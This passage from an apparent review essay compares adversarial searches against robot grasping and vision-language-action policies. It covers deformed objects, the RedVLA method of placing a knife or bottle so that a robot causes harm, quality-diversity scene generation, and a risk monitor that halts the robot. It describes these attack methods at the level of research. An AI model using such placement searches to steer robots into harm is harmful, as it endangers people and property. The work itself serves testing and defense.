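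A shape might defeat a policy because the policy is bad or because nobody could do the task with that shape, and the search alone can't distinguish the two. Retraining can help, and the recovery to 90% shows that the altered plugs were usable. There is no such evidence for grasping, the task closest to the Baxter experiments. A printed, deformed mustard bottle lowered real grasping success from 80% to 30% over 20 tries, and a deformed screwdriver lowered it from 90% to 35%. The researchers didn't retrain the grasping policy, so the new bottle may just be harder to hold.

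### A fixed grasp on an altered object

In *AdvGrasp* (2025), Wang, Han and colleagues also deformed objects, but they attacked a single grasp instead of a policy. The fingers keep their positions, and the program alters the object so that this grasp holds it less well. It minimizes

L + λ₁ε + λ₂S

L measures how much weight the grasp can carry for a given finger force, and ε is the 1992 measure of the smallest disturbance that could overcome the grasp. S is a penalty for jagged surfaces, and the two λ values are fixed weights.

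Their test of stability is stricter than any in the grasping games. In simulation, a gripper held a 1 kg object while a program pushed it in 50 directions, adding 1 N at a time. A grasp's score was the highest force at which the object didn't slip in any direction, so one weak direction lowered the score. The deformations reduced the average score over the study's 20 objects from 32.8 N to 21.6 N for a two-finger gripper and from 43.0 N to 27.4 N for a three-finger one.

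However, in 7 of the 40 combinations of object and gripper, the altered object withstood more force than the original. With a three-fingered gripper, the force a marker pen withstood rose from 15 N to 40 N. The program was trying to lower the calculated measures, so these increases are another sign that the measures only partly predict how a grasp behaves under load.

Wang and colleagues also printed original and altered versions of two objects, weighted them to 1 kg with lead balls and tried to lift them with a real gripper. The originals stayed in the gripper and the altered versions fell. The study involved no learning and left defenses to future work. A robot that saw the altered object might have chosen a different grasp, so the results concern the mechanics of a grip rather than the weaknesses of a policy.

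### One dangerous object in the way

A robot can finish its task and still do harm, for example by knocking over a bottle on the way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked for failures of this kind in VLA models. Their program adds one object to an ordinary scene and leaves the instruction unchanged. It tries to solve

maximize the average safety cost C, subject to an average task reward R ≥ δ

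The threshold δ is the reward that counts as completing the task. The second part is a feasibility condition, meant to rule out scenes in which the robot has no safe way to do its job.

The safety cost covers three kinds of harm. Some are single events, such as picking up a knife or hitting a wine bottle. Others build up, such as pressing on a drawer with more than 100 N or repeatedly striking the table. The rest depend on the order of actions. Turning on a stove and putting down a book are each safe, but putting the book on the lit burner is not.

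The program first records normal runs and marks where the hand travels, where it grasps and where it moves back and forth. It puts the dangerous object in one of those places and checks with a stand-in model that the harm can happen. Then it refines the position. After each run, it finds the point x* where the hand passed closest to the object or, for grasping harms, where the gripper closed nearest to it. The object's position p moves a short step a toward that point:

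p_new = p + a × (x* − p) / ‖x* − p‖

The step is 1 cm, and the program halves it if the object would overlap something else. The search stops as soon as the harm occurs, or after ten rounds, so refinement moves the object at most 10 cm. The program needs only the robot's movements and has no access to the model's internals.

The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the intended harm occurred, and the share in which the robot still completed its task. Zhang and colleagues also reran each finished scene on the model the program had tuned it for. The last column gives the share of individual reruns that produced the harm.

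| Model | Attack success rate | Task completed | Harm in a single rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% | 69.5% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% | 59.3% |

The gap between the first and last columns probably comes from the number of runs. VLA models don't move identically every time, and a search of up to ten rounds gives each scene several chances to go wrong. A scene that produces the harm in a quarter of runs has about a 94% chance of producing it at least once in ten. If that is the explanation, the headline figures measure how reliably the program can find a harmful run, and the last column, at a still alarming 46% to 70%, is a better guide to how often a robot would do damage in such a scene.

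Most of the effect came from the first placement. Before any refinement, one run produced the harm in 38.7% to 57.0% of scenes, depending on the model. Refinement added about 10 percentage points on average and was not very specific to the model. In single reruns, π0.5 did harm more often in scenes tuned for OpenVLA (65.4%) than in scenes tuned for π0.5 itself.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are also more vulnerable. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, and the attack succeeds far more often on OpenVLA-OFT. This makes sense, because an arm that never reaches the bowl won't pick up the knife lying on it. The evidence for a general trend is thin, however, because in the other two model families the better model's rates of task completion and attack success were only 1 to 3 points higher.

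The feasibility condition is also weaker in practice than in the formula. The formula requires the attacked robot to complete the task often enough, but the program instead assumes that moving the added object leaves a safe solution available. In one group of scenes, none of the six models completed the task. The researchers say the dangerous object distracted the models. That may be right, but then the only evidence that the task was possible is the design of the scene.

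A small test on real Franka arms with π0 and π0.5 supports the simulated results. The robots had succeeded in over 90% of attempts at three pick-and-place tasks. When there was a knife on the target object or cups along the path, harm occurred in more than 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task.

Zhang and colleagues used the failures to train a monitor and left the policy unchanged. The monitor uses π0's internal activity to compute a risk score at every step while the robot moves. They trained it on harmful runs, safe runs with the dangerous object present, and ordinary runs. If the score passes a threshold, the robot stops.

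| | Tasks seen in training | Two unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without the monitor | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Attack success rate with the monitor | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "up to 59.5%", which is a difference in percentage points. Relative to the original rate, the monitor prevented about 65% of the harm on familiar tasks and 52% on unseen ones. On unseen tasks, the robot also lost one in ten of its ordinary successes, which is a considerable drawback. The policy hasn't changed, so the robot still reaches for the knife whenever the monitor misses the danger.

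### Collecting many different failures

A search for only the worst scene will keep returning to the same one, and a policy retrained on its scenes can overfit to them, just as a protagonist can overfit to a single adversary. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by searching for variety as well as failure. It uses quality diversity, a family of methods that collect many good solutions that differ from one another instead of a single best one.

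Each scene in their search consists of 25 numbers, which give the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colors of the table and of reflections. Some combinations would not match the instruction. If the robot has to pick up "the bowl next to the plate" and the two are far apart, a repair program moves them by the smallest amount that makes the scene match.

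The VLA model then tries the task four times in each scene. The scene's score is the share of tries that fail, except that a scene in which all four fail scores 0. The researchers want scenes at the edge of what the model can do, because only those produce successful runs to learn from. The rule is crude because it discards most scenes that are very hard but possible. If the model succeeds in 10% of tries, for example, all four will fail 66% of the time.

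To measure variety, the program records the activity in the network's last layer before it outputs movements, at the start of each run. It reduces this to two numbers, which place the scene in one cell of a 100 × 100 grid. Scenes in the same cell give the model a similar first impression. The aim is to maximize

Σ over cells (highest failure rate found in that cell)

so a second scene in a cell adds nothing unless it is harder than the first. The search draws new scenes from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it toward those that earned a high reward. The reward is the failure rate P minus a threshold t for the cell. Each new scene then raises the threshold:

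t_new = 0.9 × t + 0.1 × max(P, t)

Suppose the policy fails in three of four tries on every scene in a cell. The first scene earns a reward of 0.75. After ten such scenes, the threshold has risen to about 0.49, so the next scene earns only 0.26 and the search moves on to cells it has explored less.

Zhao and colleagues ran the quality-diversity search on π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, with 3,200 simulated runs for each method. They compared it with random scenes close to the normal one and with a search that rewarded only failure. All three methods found hundreds of usable scenes, but quality diversity found more varied ones. On π0.5, the hardest model to defeat, it also found the most usable scenes.

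The researchers used the failures only to choose which scenes to take training examples from. From each scene with both failures and successes, they took the shortest successful run and trained the model to imitate it, adding some of the original training data so that the model wouldn't forget its old skills. As in *Adversarial Data Collection*, the training data contain only runs that end in success.

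The table gives each model's average success over four sets of tests: the normal tasks and scenes held back from each of the three methods.

| Retrained on scenes from | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 52.2% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| Random scenes near the normal one | 49.4% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Search for failure only | 45.5% | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| Quality diversity | 56.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |

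Testing each model on the other methods' scenes is a good safeguard against overfitting, and Goel and colleagues didn't test their retrained policies this way. Quality diversity gave the best results for every model. Its advantage is large for OpenVLA-OFT and small for the other two, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the 1.8-point lead on π0.5 could be due to chance. On the normal tasks, π0-FAST fell from 96.8% to 89.6%, and the other two models lost between 2 and 3 points.

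Another comparison, in an appendix, used random scenes from the whole permitted range, most of which were too hard. In 3,200 runs, π0-FAST had no scene with a mix of success and failure, OpenVLA-OFT had 29 on average, and π0.5 had 179. As with an adversary that always wins, a policy learns nothing from scenes it always fails. But retraining π0.5, the strongest model, on its roughly 179 mixed scenes gave an average success rate of 75.7% over the same four sets, about 7 points better than cautious random scenes and 5 points worse than quality diversity. As models improve, wide random variation may compete seriously with a targeted search, at least in a simulator, where it is practical to do many runs.

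Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Kinova arm, with 20 tries per task and model. They alternated between models to reduce the effect of changes in the lab, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended. The model retrained with quality diversity did best. A try succeeded if the robot put its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the test measured whether the robot found the bowl, not whether it could hold it.

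### The games and the searches compared

| Study | Opponent | When it acts | Its budget | What it tries to cause | Where the failures go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | A learning network | During training, after each lift | 15 shakes or 36 snatches, against a weakened grip | Loss of the object | Lower training labels |
| Duan and colleagues | A person | During training, after each simulated lift | Six straight pulls with a fixed force | Loss of the object | Lower training labels |
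| *Adversarial Data Collection* | A second person | While an operator records the task | Whatever the operator can recover from | A need to correct or retry | Demonstrations that end in success |
| Goel and colleagues | A search program | After training | Smooth changes of shape | Failure of the task | Fine-tuning, for the insertion policies only |
| Wang and colleagues (*AdvGrasp*) | A search program | After the choice of grasp | Smooth changes of shape | A weaker grip | No training |
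| Zhang and colleagues | A search program | After training | One added object, moved up to ten times | Harm | A monitor |
| Zhao and colleagues | A search program | After training | 25 numbers that describe the scene | Varied failures that the model sometimes avoids | Fine-tuning on successes in the same scenes |

The main difference, shown in the third column, is that the Baxter adversary kept learning along with the protagonist, while the later searches adapt to a fixed policy. Goel and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each searched once, retrained and then tested. Their methods and the simulator would allow them to repeat the cycle. The obstacle is probably that each cycle takes thousands of runs and another round of training on a large model.

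Only a second search can show whether retraining removed a weakness or moved it. A policy that has learned to insert five altered plugs may fail on a sixth that a new search would find in ten rounds. Neither the first attack success rate nor success on the old scenes measures this. The relevant comparison is how much more search effort it takes to find a failure after retraining than before.

One exception, *RobustVLA* (2025), brings the opponent into the training of π0. At each step, a program looks for the worst small change δ to the recorded movements, with no component larger than a limit ε, and the model trains on the result. The program also picks one of several ways to tamper with the model's input, using a rule that balances options that have worked well against those it has rarely tried. This opponent adapts as the model learns, but it changes data and never touches an object. Outside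 robotics, *GPT-Red* (2026) trains a language model to attack other language models while they learn to resist it. This is much closer in structure to the Baxter game than most red-teaming of robots is. *GPT-Red* cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that the trained attacker doesn't consider, which was also the argument for a human adversary in 2019.

Red-teaming also covers harm, which the games left out. A grasping game gives a label of 1 to a robot that picks up a knife by the blade and holds on through every pull, but Zhang and colleagues would count the same run as a failure. Duan and colleagues set the force of their attacks by hand so that the robot could still win, while the later red-team searches try to build a feasibility condition into their rules, with uneven success. These searches also run on drawers, plugs, stoves and bowls, whereas each game trained a robot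 to do one thing.

Yet none of the three searches on policies can choose a force to apply to an object in the robot's hand. Changing the shape, the scene or the lighting tests whether a robot finds and reaches the right object, and sometimes whether it can grip it. None of the three tests whether a VLA model chooses grasps that survive a sideways pull. The snatching arm of 2016 had a narrow repertoire, but it directly tested whether grasps survived a pull.

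### Did the games lead to red-teaming?

The lab procedure in the grasping games foreshadowed red-teaming of robots. The Baxter adversary searched for failures as a red team does, and Pinto and colleagues then retrained the grasping policy, which goes beyond what many red-team studies do. However, they treated the attacks as a means of training and published little about them, whereas the failures are a red-team study's main finding.

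There is little evidence that the grasping studies of 2016 and 2019 influenced the four red-teaming papers, none of which cites either study. Goel and colleagues trace their approach to cybersecurity and to tests of vision and language models. Zhang and colleagues begin with red-teaming of language models and argue that its methods ignore physical causes of harm. Wang and colleagues start from adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. They cite another grasping paper from 2019, *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, but its aim was to design objects that are hard to grasp from any angle, and it trained no opponent.

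The only personal link is Stefanos Nikolaidis, who co-authored the 2019 study with human adversaries and was one of three equal advisers on the October 2026 paper. The October paper traces its origins to a different part of his work. From 2021 on, he and his colleagues used quality diversity to generate situations in which robots that work with people perform badly. Other researchers applied the technique to finding prompts that make language models respond unsafely, and his group then used it to find instructions that make VLA models fail. The October paper extends this from instructions to scenes.

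The documented sources of red-teaming for robots are security testing, adversarial examples and tests of language models. The grasping games used a similar procedure, but to correct labels that were too generous. The only evidence that they influenced red-teaming is one shared author, who once had people pull objects from a robot's hand and may well have kept the idea in mind. The missing citation doesn't prove that the earlier work had no influence.

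### Policies that no one has tested this way

The most recent model in any of these tests is π0.5, from 2025. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, has since released more capable models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented one of them in April 2026, with experiments on dexterity, following instructions and combining known skills in new ways. No red-team test of π0.7 appears to have been published. If Zhang and colleagues are right that better models are easier to lead into harm, the newer models need such tests at least as much as the older ones. But that pattern came mainly from one pair of models, and it can't predict how π0.7 would do.

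Access to robot policies became easier on October 13, 2026, when Physical Intelligence announced that outside users could fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots through a hosted service, still in a test phase. Searches that use only the robot's behavior, such as those for altered shapes and dangerous objects, could in principle work through this service, given a simulator that matches the robot. The quality diversity search and the monitor use activity inside the network, so they would need more than the robot's movements. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson have announced Convergent Robotics, an organization for red-teaming and technical research on robot safety.

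Defenses learned on some tasks may transfer to others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, defended VLA models against tampered camera images on some tasks, then added the resulting change in the network's weights to models for other tasks. On a real robot facing printed patterns designed to confuse it, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8% without any adversarial training on the new tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether a firmer grip transfers in the same way, for example by training a model against pulls on a bottle and then checking how it holds a hammer.
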